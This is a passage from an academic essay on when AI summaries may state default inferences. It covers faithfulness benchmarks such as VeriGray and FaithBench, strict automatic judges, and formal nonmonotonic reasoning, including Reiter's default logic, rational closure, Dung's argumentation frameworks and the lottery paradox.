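Two graduate students labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries and had to cite a reliable web page for each Out-Dependent label. They judged 74% faithful, about 15% unfaithful (Contradicting or Fabricated) and 9% Out-Dependent. The unfaithful share was about 6% for GPT-5, 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The documents came from FaithBench, so these rates may also be higher than usual.

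Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 3% in VeriGray is surprisingly low next to its 49% in FaithBench. The first figure counts sentences and the second counts summaries, but VeriGray's summaries average about five sentences, so a 3% rate would put an unfaithful sentence in at most about 15% of them. Ding and colleagues reused FaithBench's summaries but removed some of the documents, which may explain part of the gap. The rest probably comes from the two groups of annotators judging the same kind of text differently.

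Ding and colleagues found little dependence between the labels of neighbouring sentences. If the 9% of sentences that are Out-Dependent are spread independently, about 38% of five-sentence summaries contain at least one (1 − 0.91⁵) and would fail a test that allowed no outside knowledge.

### Where default conclusions fall

None of these works considers a case like Maya's booking, so the classifications below are our own application of their definitions.

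| Standard | Booked a morning flight | Flew to Denver | Sat in seat 14C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dagan's typical reader | Entailed | Probably entailed | Not entailed |
| FaithBench | Consistent | Benign or questionable | Unwanted |
| Ferracane and colleagues | Consistent | Circumstantial inference | Unsupported |
| VeriGray | Supported | Fabricated | Fabricated |

VeriGray has the most precise definitions, but it is the only one of the four that puts the trip to Denver in the same class as the seat number. The booking doesn't entail that Maya flew, or that she didn't. Adding the default "people normally take the flights they book" to E still doesn't entail that she flew, because the default and the booking could both be true even if Maya overslept and missed the flight. So D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and E ∪ D ⊭ s, which is the definition of Fabricated. "Everyone takes the flights they book" would give the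 entailment, but it is false, so it can't count as knowledge of the world.

The Out-Dependent label doesn't solve this problem because it covers facts missing from the source, not rules with exceptions. VeriGray's "Fabricated" label is therefore broader than the sense of fabrication used for seat 14C, a detail that no accepted general rule supports.

A defeater doesn't change VeriGray's label either. Suppose the file also records that Maya cancelled on 2 March. "Maya flew to Denver" was a sensible inference and is now an unreasonable one, but VeriGray still labels it Fabricated because she could have booked again, so the file doesn't strictly entail that she stayed at home.

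Adding a hedge might help, because "on this evidence, Maya probably flew" arguably follows from D and E together if E includes the fact that most people with such bookings fly. The hedged claim would then be Out-Dependent.

VeriGray's annotators seem to have been less strict than its definitions. Wearing a green jacket doesn't entail having won the Masters, because members of Augusta National, the club that hosts the tournament, wear them too. When the wearer is a famous professional golfer, it is safe to infer a win, but the inference is still defeasible. The annotation guidelines also treat quotations from named sources as reliable, so a summary may state their contents as fact. "The minister said that the bridge is safe" doesn't entail that the bridge is safe, so the guidelines in effect assume by default that named sources tell the truth. The guidelines treat anonymous sources as uncertain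 and require the summary to convey this.

These choices are reasonable, and they show how hard it is to summarise using only what the source entails. But the definitions give no reason to accept the defaults about jackets and ministers while rejecting the one about flights. A definition of support that allowed stated defaults could distinguish the inference about Denver from the claim about seat 14C and make such choices explicit.

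### How strict automatic judges behave

Ding and colleagues came close to telling their automatic judges to reject any doubtful sentence, as a cautious developer might. Their prompt allowed a summary to be weaker or less certain than the document, but told the judges to consider the Fabricated label if any part was stronger or more certain. They didn't run the same judges without this instruction, so we can't tell how much difference it made.

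The instruction didn't make every judge strict. The results below exclude Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences, and the last column is derived from the published recall and balanced accuracy.

| Judge | Unfaithful sentences caught | Flagged sentences that were unfaithful | Faithful sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21% | 90% | about 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 70% | about 6% |
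| GPT-5 with web pages | 72% | 75% | about 5% |

DeepSeek-V3 accepted almost four fifths of the unfaithful sentences. GPT-5 caught far more of them but also rejected more good sentences, at a rate of 6%. If these false alarms occur independently, GPT-5 would reject at least one sentence in about 27% of five-sentence summaries that contain no unfaithful sentence.

The judges also tended to label Out-Dependent sentences as faithful. Ding and colleagues suggest that the judges used outside knowledge without realising it. A judge might accept the conclusion about Maya's flight for the same reason, but Ding and colleagues didn't test default conclusions separately.

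A developer can also be strict by accepting only the sentences a judge is surest about. Ding and colleagues ranked the labels from Contradicting up to Explicitly-Supported and found that raising the lowest label they would accept reduced the hallucination rate among accepted sentences. GPT-5 with web pages could accept over 60% of sentences with a hallucination rate below 4%. But about 74% of all sentences were faithful, so a cutoff that accepts little more than 60% must also exclude many faithful ones. Ding and colleagues propose sending the excluded sentences to human experts, which takes time but avoids discarding the inferences.

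Zhang and colleagues examined cases where model judges were stricter than people. They had five open models judge individual sentences in four existing benchmarks, where human annotators had labeled each summary only as a whole. They then reviewed a sample of summaries that people had approved but that contained a sentence all five models had rejected. They confirmed that 61 of the 78 rejected sentences were unfaithful. For the other 17, the models had been too strict or the sentence was unclear.

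When several judges agree against a human label, they are usually right by a source-only standard. The human labels often followed the average quality of a summary's sentences more closely than that of its worst sentence, which suggests that people forgave isolated errors. But the reviewer also checked only whether the source supported each sentence, so a reasonable default conclusion stated as fact could count as a confirmed error. The confirmed errors did include overstatements.

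### When literalism is worth its cost

The case for literalism is strongest where a reader must be able to trace every statement to a record. Ferracane and colleagues note that inferring diabetes from a conversation about blood sugar matters much more than inferring that two people are related. If a model adds the diagnosis to a summary of the consultation, the next doctor may assume a colleague established it and may never see the conversation itself.

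Similar problems arise in law and finance. A lawyer needs to know whether a tenant gave notice or only drafted a letter. An auditor checking Maya's expenses needs to know that the file contains a booking but no proof of travel. The sentence "Maya flew to Denver" would hide that lack of proof.

Experts also lose relatively little under literalism. A doctor who reads the blood sugar results can draw the obvious conclusion without help, and may know of a defeater that isn't in the notes, such as a drug that raises blood sugar. A patient reading the same results may not know what they normally indicate. Literalism therefore does the most harm when the reader doesn't know the default.

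Strict standards are also easier to apply consistently, as the drop in agreement on FaithBench's intermediate labels suggests, but they don't remove disagreement. One VeriGray summary states that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if the protests were in 2007, but not if the move was. In FaithBench, a passage described the 46th year of the Booker Prize and a summary gave the year as 2014. Every annotator marked this as consistent, although working out the date requires outside knowledge.

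A literal answer can also mislead. The file contains Maya's booking for a flight to Denver on 3 March. If someone asks where she was that evening, "the file does not record where she was" is true, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the file contains no evidence on the question.

The need to trace statements is a good reason to separate recorded facts from inferences, but a summary can do that and still include the inferences. "Booked a flight to Denver for 3 March; no record of boarding; probably travelled" gives the auditor everything the literal version does. Leaving the inference out is safer when the qualification is likely to get lost, for example when staff copy the summary into a form that allows only "travelled" or "did not travel".

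## Default rules and orderings of normality

VeriGray's definitions put the trip to Denver in the same class as seat 14C because they count only strict entailment as support. Since the late 1970s, logicians and computer scientists have tried to define a weaker kind of support precisely. Under a good definition, Maya's trip should follow from her booking but no longer follow once she cancels, and her seat number should never follow. Some theories extend ordinary logic with rules that have exceptions, some rank situations by how normal they are, and others weigh arguments against each other.

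### Reiter's default logic

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated defaults as extra rules of inference and described their results as beliefs that later observations may overturn. A default in this system has three parts:

(γ : θ) / τ

The prerequisite γ is something the reasoner must already believe. The justification θ must be consistent with everything the reasoner believes. If both conditions hold, the reasoner may add the conclusion τ. "Justification" is a slightly misleading name, because nobody needs evidence for θ, only a lack of evidence against it. A suitable default for Maya's booking is

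(she booked : she flew and did not cancel) / she flew.

This is what Minsky wanted for crossing the road, since the reasoner doesn't have to prove that there is no obstacle.

"Everything the reasoner believes" includes the conclusions of other defaults, so applying one default can prevent another from applying. Reiter dealt with this by defining an extension, which is a set of beliefs that a reasoner could reasonably end up with. It contains the known facts, the conclusions of all the defaults that apply, whatever follows logically from these, and nothing else. In symbols, let Γ be the facts, Δ the defaults and Cn(X) the logical consequences of X. A set E is an extension if it is the union of the stages E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on, where

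E₀ = Γ

Eᵢ₊₁ = Cn(Eᵢ) ∪ {τ : (γ : θ)/τ ∈ Δ, γ ∈ Eᵢ and ¬θ ∉ E}.

The last condition compares θ with the finished set E, which we don't have while building the stages. We therefore have to guess E and check that the stages together produce it.

If the booking is the only fact, we can guess that E contains the booking, "she flew" and their logical consequences. The booking satisfies the prerequisite, and nothing in E contradicts "she flew and did not cancel", so the default adds "she flew". The stages then produce exactly the set we guessed, so that set is an extension. If we guess instead that E contains only the booking and its consequences, the default still adds "she flew", so that guess fails. The only extension includes the trip to Denver.

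If we then learn that she cancelled, that fact contradicts "she flew and did not cancel", so the default can't apply, whatever else we guess. The only extension contains the booking, the cancellation and their logical consequences. It contains neither "she flew" nor "she did not fly", which is reasonable because she might have booked again.

The claim that Maya sat in seat 14C is not in the extension in either case, however plausible it sounds. Neither the booking nor the trip entails it, and no default has it as a conclusion. If we added the sensible default that passengers normally have a seat, the extension would include "Maya had a seat", but still no seat number.

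Some sets of defaults have no extension. Imagine a default that lets us conclude that θ is false whenever nothing contradicts θ. If we draw the conclusion, something now contradicts θ, so the default should not have applied. If we don't draw it, the default applies after all. This can't happen with normal defaults, in which the justification and the conclusion are the same:

(she booked : she flew) / she flew.

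A set of normal defaults always has at least one extension, but these simpler rules handle the cancellation badly. It is logically possible to cancel and still fly, so "she cancelled" doesn't contradict "she flew", and the default still applies unless another rule blocks it when someone cancels.

### Conflicting defaults

The standard example of a conflict is the Nixon diamond, named after the shape of its diagram. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists, and Republicans normally are not. If we apply the default about Quakers first, we conclude that Nixon was a pacifist, which stops the default about Republicans from applying. The reverse happens if we start with the default about Republicans. This gives two consistent extensions, and logic gives no reason to prefer either.

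A sceptical reasoner accepts only what is in every extension, so it has no opinion on whether Nixon was a pacifist. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever is in at least one extension, so it accepts both that he was and that he wasn't. Credulous conclusions make more sense as a list of defensible positions than as a set of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such a list is useful when someone will choose between the positions on practical grounds, while sceptical acceptance is suited to deciding what to add to one's beliefs.

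| Claim | Extensions that contain it | Sceptical reasoner | Credulous reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya flew to Denver (booking only) | The only one | Accepts | Accepts |
| Nixon was a pacifist | One of two | Does not accept | Accepts |
| Maya sat in seat 14C | None | Does not accept | Does not accept |

A sceptical reasoner would abstain on Nixon's pacifism because the evidence conflicts, and on the seat number because there is no evidence. An assistant could still usefully report that Nixon's religion suggests he was a pacifist and his party suggests he was not, but it would have nothing to report about the seat.

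Sometimes the extensions agree on a conclusion for incompatible reasons. Suppose that Quakers are normally doves, Republicans are normally hawks, and both doves and hawks are normally interested in politics. Nixon is then interested in politics in both extensions, although we can't say whether he is a dove or a hawk. Logicians disagree about whether a sceptical reasoner should accept such a "floating" conclusion. The philosopher John Horty argued in 1994 that the answer depends on how valuable the conclusion is compared with the harm of being wrong, which also sets the threshold for abstaining.

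### Why the more specific rule should win

Suppose Tweety is a penguin. All penguins are birds, birds normally fly, and penguins normally don't. If we write the last two rules as normal defaults, we again get two extensions, one in which Tweety flies and one in which she doesn't, so a sceptical reasoner draws no conclusion about whether she flies.

Having no opinion is a mistake here. Anyone who states that penguins don't fly already knows that penguins are birds, so the rule about penguins takes the rule about birds into account. In general, a default about a more specific class overrides a conflicting default about a wider one. Plain default logic cannot compare two defaults, so it treats Tweety's case the same way as Nixon's.

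One remedy is to rewrite the rules. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, observed that defaults which look normal in isolation can interact to produce anomalous conclusions, and that some of them need a more complicated form. The rule about birds becomes

(bird : flies and is not a penguin) / flies,

which has the same form as our rule about Maya's cancellation. But whoever writes the rule must then name every other exception as well, which brings back the endless list. There is also a technical cost, which Reiter and Criscuolo (1981), in *On Interacting Defaults*, point out: sets of defaults in this form need not have extensions.

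Another remedy keeps the rules unchanged and adds a preference between them. *On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985) defined a preference for the explanation that uses the most specific knowledge. Horty later put an explicit order on the defaults and kept only the extensions that respect it. In the Tweety example, that leaves the extension where Tweety doesn't fly. The order can reflect specificity, the reliability of different sources or, in law, the principle that a later statute overrides an earlier one. This makes the method flexible, but somebody has to supply the order.

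Another objection is that default logic can give a true statement about what is normal the same effect as a false one. In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990), Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor compare two statements about birds. "Normally, a bird either is not a penguin or flies" is true because birds normally fly, but "If a bird is a penguin, it normally flies" is false. In default logic, the natural translation of the first statement lets us conclude "not a penguin, or flies" whenever that is consistent with our other beliefs. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, it follows that she flies, just as if we had accepted the second statement.

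### Conclusions that hold in the most normal situations

Kraus and colleagues build on an idea that Yoav Shoham had stated in general form a few years earlier. We order possible situations by how normal they are instead of adding rules of inference. A conclusion β follows by default from a premise α if β is true in all the most normal situations where α is true. We write this as α ⇝ β and read it as "if α, normally β".

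In the most normal situations in which Maya has booked a flight to Denver, she doesn't cancel or oversleep, so it follows from the booking that she flies. When we learn that she cancelled, we look instead at the most normal situations that include a cancellation, and in those she doesn't fly. Adding a premise can therefore remove a conclusion because it changes which situations we consider, even though our beliefs about what is normal stay the same.

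Seat 14C is no more normal than seat 22A, so Maya sits in 14C in some of the most normal situations and in a different seat in others. Neither "she sat in 14C" nor "she did not sit in 14C" therefore follows by default. The second claim is about 99% likely, so "normal" can't simply mean "probable". This difference is central to the lottery paradox.

Kraus and colleagues also separate three kinds of information. Hard constraints have no exceptions, such as "dogs are mammals". Conditional assertions describe how the world generally behaves, such as "birds normally fly". The third kind describes the case at hand. The claim that Maya booked a morning flight needs only the line in her file and the hard constraint that 9:40 a.m. is in the morning. The claim about her trip to Denver also needs a conditional assertion about people who book flights. A system that kept the three kinds separate could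 show users which kind of support each claim has.

### The rules of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor

Once we give up monotonicity, we need to know which rules still hold. Kraus and colleagues propose six for what they call preferential reasoning.

| Rule | If we have | Then we also have |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | any α | α ⇝ α |
| Left logical equivalence | α ⇝ γ, and α is logically equivalent to β | β ⇝ γ |
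| Right weakening | α ⇝ β, and β entails γ | α ⇝ γ |
| Or | α ⇝ γ and β ⇝ γ | (α or β) ⇝ γ |
| Cut | α ⇝ β and (α and β) ⇝ γ | α ⇝ γ |
| Cautious monotonicity | α ⇝ β and α ⇝ γ | (α and β) ⇝ γ |

They explain the last two with a racehorse called Fireball. Suppose we expect rain tonight and, if it rains, we expect Fireball to win tomorrow. By cut, we expect Fireball to win. Now suppose we expect both rain and a win for Fireball. By cautious monotonicity, we should still expect Fireball to win after it rains. Together, the two rules mean that learning something we already expected changes none of our other conclusions.

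This is important for any system that looks things up, and sceptical default logic doesn't guarantee it. Take three normal defaults:

- People who book a flight to Denver normally take it.
- People who fly to Denver are normally there that evening.
- People who are in Denver on a given evening normally did not fly there that day.

The booking alone gives one extension, in which Maya flew and was in Denver that evening. The last default can't apply, because we conclude that she was in Denver only by first concluding that she flew. If a hotel receipt then confirms that she was in Denver, the last default no longer depends on the first two, so there is a second extension, in which she didn't fly. A sceptical reasoner therefore stops believing that she flew, even though the receipt only confirmed what the reasoner had already predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more abstract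 example of the same failure, using only two defaults.

Kraus and colleagues prove that a consequence relation obeys the six rules exactly when some ordering of situations generates it. Other researchers arrived at the same rules from different starting points, including degrees of surprise and probabilities arbitrarily close to 1. Most psychological studies also find that people reason roughly as the rules require, although some results are disputed. These findings make it less likely that the rules are an artifact of one formalism.

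Some familiar patterns are missing from the list. Transitivity would let us go from "penguins are birds" and "birds normally fly" to "penguins normally fly". Contraposition would let us turn any "if α, normally β" into "if not β, normally not α". Adding either to the six rules would restore full monotonicity, so new information could never remove a conclusion.

### Irrelevant details and rational monotonicity

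The six rules have a serious weakness: they don't let a reasoner ignore irrelevant details. Suppose our only assertion is that people who book flights normally take them. We can't use the rules to conclude that people who book flights and own a dog normally take them, because in some permissible orderings the dog owners are the abnormal ones. Every real case is full of such details. Maya, for example, booked a 9:40 flight from Boston in March. A reasoner who used only the six rules would therefore hardly ever reach a default conclusion about a real person, which is almost as restrictive as literalism.

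Lehmann and Magidor, in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (1992), argue for a further rule, rational monotonicity:

If α ⇝ γ, and it is not the case that α ⇝ not β, then (α and β) ⇝ γ.

When we learn a new fact, we should keep all our conclusions unless we had expected that fact to be false. Nothing about the booking suggests that Maya doesn't own a dog, so if we learn that she does, we should still conclude that she will take the trip.

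Rational monotonicity is more controversial than cautious monotonicity. In 1994, Robert Stalnaker gave a counterexample about composers. Suppose we believe by default that Verdi was Italian and that Bizet and Satie were French. We then learn that Verdi and Bizet came from the same country. We no longer know which country, but we still conclude that Satie was French, and we have no reason to deny that Verdi and Satie were compatriots. If we then learn that they were, all three must have come from the same country, which could be Italy. It seems reasonable to stop concluding that Satie was French, but rational monotonicity doesn't allow this.

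Lehmann and Magidor prove that if we accept only what holds in every ordering that fits our assertions and obeys rational monotonicity, we get exactly the same conclusions as from the original six rules. The problem with dog owners therefore remains. To get more conclusions, we have to choose one particular ordering.

### Ranking birds and penguins step by step

Lehmann and Magidor choose the ordering that makes every situation as normal as the assertions allow. They call the resulting set of conclusions the rational closure. Judea Pearl's System Z, published in 1990, is equivalent to it. Both rank each situation, with 0 for the most normal.

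Consider three assertions: birds normally fly, penguins are normally birds, and penguins normally don't fly.

1. Treat all three as if they had no exceptions. A bird could still exist, as long as it flew and wasn't a penguin, so birds have rank 0. A penguin could not exist, because it would have to fly and not fly. Penguins are therefore exceptional.
2. Drop the assertion about birds and keep the two about penguins, since only penguins are exceptional. A penguin can now exist if it is a bird and doesn't fly, so penguins have rank 1.
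3. Drop the assertions about penguins too, since penguins are no longer exceptional. Anything that was impossible until now, such as a flying penguin, gets rank 2.

| Situation | Rank |
|---|---|
| A bird that flies | 0 |
| A bird that does not fly | 1 |
| A penguin that does not fly | 1 |
| A penguin that flies | 2 |

A conclusion β follows from α if "α and β" has a lower rank than "α and not β". Birds fly, because flying birds have rank 0 and non-flying birds have rank 1. Penguins don't, because non-flying penguins have rank 1 and flying penguins have rank 2. The more specific assertion takes precedence without a stated priority. Irrelevant details don't change the conclusions, so green birds fly and black penguins don't. The method needs little computation by the standards of the field, since with n assertions in propositional logic, the number of consistency checks grows no faster than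 n².

For Maya, we can assert that people who book a flight normally take it and that people who book and then cancel normally don't. The same steps give rank 0 to booking and flying, rank 1 to cancelling and not flying, and rank 2 to cancelling and flying. We conclude that she flew if we know only about the booking, and that she didn't if we also know about the cancellation. Sitting in 14C and sitting elsewhere both have rank 0 given the booking, so we can't conclude anything about her seat. Rational closure also passes the hotel receipt test, because with the three Denver assertions we still conclude that she flew after learning that she was in Denver.

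But if nobody had included the assertion about cancelling, "cancelled and flew" would have rank 0 and "cancelled and did not fly" rank 1, so we would still conclude that Maya flew. Rational closure would treat her cancellation as irrelevant, just as it treats her dog. Any method that ignores what its assertions don't mention will also ignore a defeater that somebody forgot to include.

It can also produce conclusions that nobody would think to assert. Lehmann and Magidor add to the Nixon example that rich people are normally Republicans. It then follows that Quakers are normally not rich, because a rich Quaker would probably be both a pacifist and not a pacifist. They admit that this is "perhaps more debatable". None of the assertions is about Quakers' wealth, and a reader who saw only the conclusion might well think it was made up.

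### The drowning problem

Rational closure is too cautious about exceptional classes. Suppose we add the assertion that birds normally have wings. Penguins are exceptional because they don't fly, so in the second step we drop every assertion about birds in general, including the one about wings. Penguins with wings and penguins without them then both have rank 1, and we cannot conclude that penguins have wings. Logicians call this the drowning problem, in which an unrelated property is lost along with the one that has an exception.

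The same thing happens to Maya. People who book flights normally receive a confirmation email, and a later cancellation gives no reason to doubt that she got one. But the cancellation makes her exceptional, so rational closure supports no conclusion about the email. This over-abstention comes from the definition of "follows", not from uncertainty about the facts. Plain default logic avoids the problem because each default applies or fails separately, but it doesn't give the penguin rule priority.

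Lehmann and Magidor defend rational closure's caution with an example in which Swedes are normally tall and blond. If Jon is a short Swede, rational closure doesn't conclude whether he is blond. They think this is right because it is easier to correct than inferring that he is. If short Swedes turn out to be normally blond, we can add that assertion. But if we had inferred that Jon is blond and then found that only half of short Swedes are, we couldn't cancel the inference by asserting that short Swedes are normally not blond, because that would be false.

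This argument assumes a language that can express only positive assertions of the form "if α, normally β". Someone who could write "being Swedish and short is no guide to hair colour" could correct the mistake directly. It also assumes that someone will notice the missing assertions and add them, which is unlikely for a general assistant that could be asked millions of different questions.

In 1995, Lehmann proposed a less cautious method, lexicographic closure. It ranks a situation as more normal if it violates fewer assertions, comparing violations of more specific assertions first. A flightless penguin with wings violates only "birds fly", while one without wings also violates "birds have wings". The winged penguin is more normal, so we conclude that penguins have wings.

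A drawback of counting violations is that the conclusions depend on how the same information is divided into assertions. Suppose Anne, Phil and Frank each normally come to parties, and we learn that either Frank is absent or both Anne and Phil are. Under lexicographic closure, we conclude that Frank is absent, because that violates one assertion instead of two. But if "Anne and Phil normally both come" were written as a single assertion, each possibility would violate one, and we couldn't conclude which is true.

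Counting violated defaults cannot settle which other properties we should stop expecting of an exception. The philosopher Robert Koons has proposed using causal relations instead. Strong forelimb muscles are causally connected with flight, so we should not expect a flightless bird to have them, but we can still expect it to have properties unrelated to flight. This seems the right kind of answer, but it requires detailed knowledge of each case. For example, penguins are flightless but have strong forelimb muscles because they swim with their wings.

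### What separates a default conclusion from a fabrication

In default logic, the clearest default conclusions are in every extension and depend on at least one default. A fabrication is in no extension, because neither the facts nor any chain of applicable defaults leads to it. Contested claims, such as Nixon's pacifism, are in some extensions but not others.

In an ordering of normality, a default conclusion is true in all the most normal situations that fit the evidence, but not in every situation that fits it. A fabrication is false in at least some of the most normal ones. This test is simpler, but it does not distinguish conflicting evidence from no evidence. Rational closure ranks Nixon being a pacifist and Nixon not being one as equally normal, just as it ranks seat 14C and the other seats as equally normal. A developer who wants a model to report a conflict would therefore need to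 look at the extensions or the arguments behind them.

Both accounts take the defaults as given and assume they are sound. If someone adds "passengers on morning flights from Boston normally sit in 14C", default logic puts that seat in the extension and rational closure ranks it above other seats. Neither provides a way to detect that the rule was invented. Lehmann and Magidor leave open where such knowledge comes from but suggest that causes, conventions of speech and statistics may each supply some of it in different ways.

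A language model doesn't come with a list of approved defaults, so a person or the model itself has to state them. If the model states them, it could invent a rule as easily as a seat number. An invented rule is easier to catch, though, because it applies to many cases. An airline's records for other passengers would show that people on morning flights don't normally sit in 14C, even if the record of Maya's seat no longer exists.

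## Arguments, defeaters and the limits of high probability

Default logic and orderings of normality can show that a conclusion no longer follows, but not always why. Representing the arguments themselves and how they defeat each other helps explain what went wrong with an inference. Lawyers have long reasoned this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that exceptional conditions can defeat the claim that a contract exists, even when an agreement meets the standard definition of one.

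### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock divided defeaters into two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion in this case, but not a reason to think the conclusion is false.

Suppose every swan you have seen is white, so you conclude that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that some aren't, which rebuts your conclusion. Then Simon, whom you trust, tells you that Herbert is incompetent, which undercuts the inference from Herbert's testimony. You still believe that Herbert said it, and he could be right by accident, but his testimony no longer gives you a reason to think some swans aren't white.

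Either kind of defeater could affect the conclusion that Maya flew to Denver. "She was seen in Boston that evening" is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think she stayed there. "This note was copied from another passenger's record" is an undercutting defeater because it means the booking was someone else's and so is no evidence of where Maya went.

After the sighting, an assistant should say that Maya seems to have stayed in Boston, or that the evidence conflicts. After the copying error comes to light, it should say that it doesn't know. It can't choose between these responses from a confidence score alone, because a score of 0.5 could come from strong evidence on both sides or from no evidence at all.

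Further reasoning from the same information can also defeat an earlier conclusion, as Pollock notes. Someone might reread Maya's file, for example, and realise that the passenger number beside the booking isn't hers.

### Dung's argumentation frameworks

In the swan example, Simon's remark defeats the objection to your original conclusion, so you can accept that conclusion again. Logicians call this reinstatement. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gives a simple mathematical account of it based only on which arguments attack which, regardless of their content.

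An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a set of ordered pairs (X, Y) of arguments in which X attacks Y. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if, for every argument that attacks it, some member of S attacks the attacker. The characteristic function F takes a set S and returns all the arguments acceptable with respect to S. The grounded extension is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. In a finite framework, we can find it by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly until the set stops changing.

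Consider three arguments about Maya:

- **A:** She booked the flight, and people normally take the flights they book, so she flew to Denver.
- **B:** A colleague reports seeing her in Boston that evening, so she did not fly.
- **C:** The colleague's diary shows that the sighting was on 2 March, so the report is no guide to 3 March.

A and B attack each other because their conclusions conflict. C attacks B, and nothing attacks C. The attacks are therefore (A, B), (B, A) and (C, B), and the calculation takes three steps:

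1. F(∅) = {C}. The empty set can't defend anything, so only an argument with no attackers is acceptable.
2. F({C}) = {A, C}. The only attacker of A is B, and C attacks B.
3. F({A, C}) = {A, C}. B is still unacceptable, because nothing in the set attacks C.

The grounded extension is {A, C}, so we again conclude that Maya flew. Without C, A and B form a Nixon diamond, so even the first step returns nothing and a sceptical reasoner draws no conclusion about the trip.

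If we keep all three arguments and add D, that the booking was copied from another passenger's record, then D attacks A and nothing attacks D. The grounded extension becomes {C, D}, which contains neither the argument that Maya flew nor the argument that she didn't. A system that computed this could abstain and explain that the booking was someone else's and the sighting was on the wrong day.

Dung proves that several earlier theories are special cases of his own. Reiter's extensions correspond to Dung's stable extensions, which are sets of arguments that don't attack each other but attack every argument outside the set. One of Pollock's theories gives the grounded extension whenever each argument has finitely many attackers.

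A grounded extension always exists, whereas in default logic one paradoxical default can eliminate every extension, and with them any conclusion about unrelated matters. In Dung's framework, the paradoxical argument attacks itself, and the unrelated conclusions remain.

Like default logic, an argumentation framework can't detect an invented claim, because it accepts any argument that nothing attacks. Developers therefore need separate rules for what counts as an argument, such as requiring it to start from facts in the file and use only accepted defaults.

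Arguments also differ in strength. A boarding record should outweigh a vague sighting, and we can represent this by removing the weaker argument's attack on the stronger one. But somebody has to judge which is weaker, and theorists have struggled to turn such judgements into a general rule. Pollock published one in 1995 but later decided it was incorrect, and he thought only that a replacement from 2002 "may be correct".

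### Whether probabilities could do the same work

Probabilities already allow for degrees of strength, and they can reproduce the withdrawal and return of a conclusion. Suppose that 85% of people with Maya's booking fly. Suppose too that a colleague would report seeing her in Boston 40% of the time if she stayed, and 2% of the time if she flew. The report then lowers the probability that she flew to

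(0.85 × 0.02) / (0.85 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.40) ≈ 0.22.

When we learn that the sighting was a day earlier, the probability returns to about 0.85. A system with a threshold of 0.75 would accept the conclusion, withdraw it and accept it again, as happens in Dung's calculation.

The undercutting defeater is more awkward for a probability threshold. If the booking was someone else's, we have only the general rate at which people in Boston fly to Denver on a given day, which is far below 1%. The claim "Maya did not fly to Denver" is then over 99% probable, so a threshold would let the system assert it, even though we have learned only that someone mixed up two records.

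### The lottery paradox

The philosopher Henry Kyburg described a more general version of this problem in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. A reasoner with a threshold of 0.99 therefore accepts that ticket 1 will lose, ticket 2 will lose, and so on up to ticket 1,000. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, but the reasoner knows that one will. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because a large enough lottery recreates the problem for any threshold below 1.

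To avoid the paradox, we must reject at least one of three assumptions: that we may accept any claim that is probable enough, that we may accept the combination of any claims we accept, and that we should never accept a contradiction.

Maya's seat is a similar case. Suppose her flight was full and had 180 seats, and that if she flew, she was equally likely to have had any of them.

| Claim | Probability |
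|---|---|
| She flew to Denver | 85% |
| She sat in seat 14C | about 0.5% |
| She did not sit in seat 14C | about 99.5% |
| She did not sit in any of the 180 seats | 15% |

A filter with a threshold of 0.9 withholds the claim that she flew to Denver but accepts that she did not sit in 14C, or in any given one of the other 179 seats. Together, those 180 accepted claims imply that she wasn't on the plane, which is only 15% probable. If we lower the threshold to 0.8, the filter also accepts that she flew to Denver, and the accepted claims can't all be true.

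The more probable claim also seems less fit to assert. If an assistant told us that Maya didn't sit in 14C, we would assume it had seen a boarding pass or a seating plan, but the note gives no more reason to exclude 14C than any other seat. "She flew" is riskier, and some people would want to add "probably", but the booking is at least a reason to believe it about her in particular.

### Collective defeat

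Pollock's solution treats the lottery as a conflict between arguments. The odds give us an argument that ticket 1 will lose. But they give us equally good arguments that tickets 2 to 1,000 will lose, and if all of those lose, ticket 1 must win. The argument about ticket 1 therefore has a rebutting defeater, and so does the argument about every other ticket. Pollock calls this collective defeat. We should conclude only that each ticket is very unlikely to win.

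This solution must not reject conclusions we should keep. If Maya was on the plane, then for each seat there is a strong argument that she wasn't in it. Together, the 180 arguments imply that she had no seat and so wasn't on the plane. A careless theory would let this implication defeat the conclusion that she flew. Pollock's own 1986 theory had an equivalent flaw, because it implied that we shouldn't believe a newspaper's description of an ordinary lottery.

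Pollock's 1995 theory avoids the mistake by considering every consistent way of marking conclusions as defeated or undefeated. In each, at least one of the 180 claims about seats is defeated, so the claims never combine into an argument against the trip. We can accept "She flew" because it is undefeated in every marking, whereas each claim about a particular seat is defeated in at least one.

Pollock also argues that justification can't be a probability. Suppose a pollster interviews 100 people and is 99% sure of each recorded answer. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 records are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If justification were a probability, she would not be justified in reporting that 79 of the 100 preferred one product, which Pollock thinks is absurd.

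The example isn't decisive. If one record in a hundred is wrong on average, the pollster would do better to report that about 79 people preferred it. The calculation still matters for long answers, because a model could assign 99% probability to each of 100 claims and still probably have made a mistake somewhere.

### Normic support

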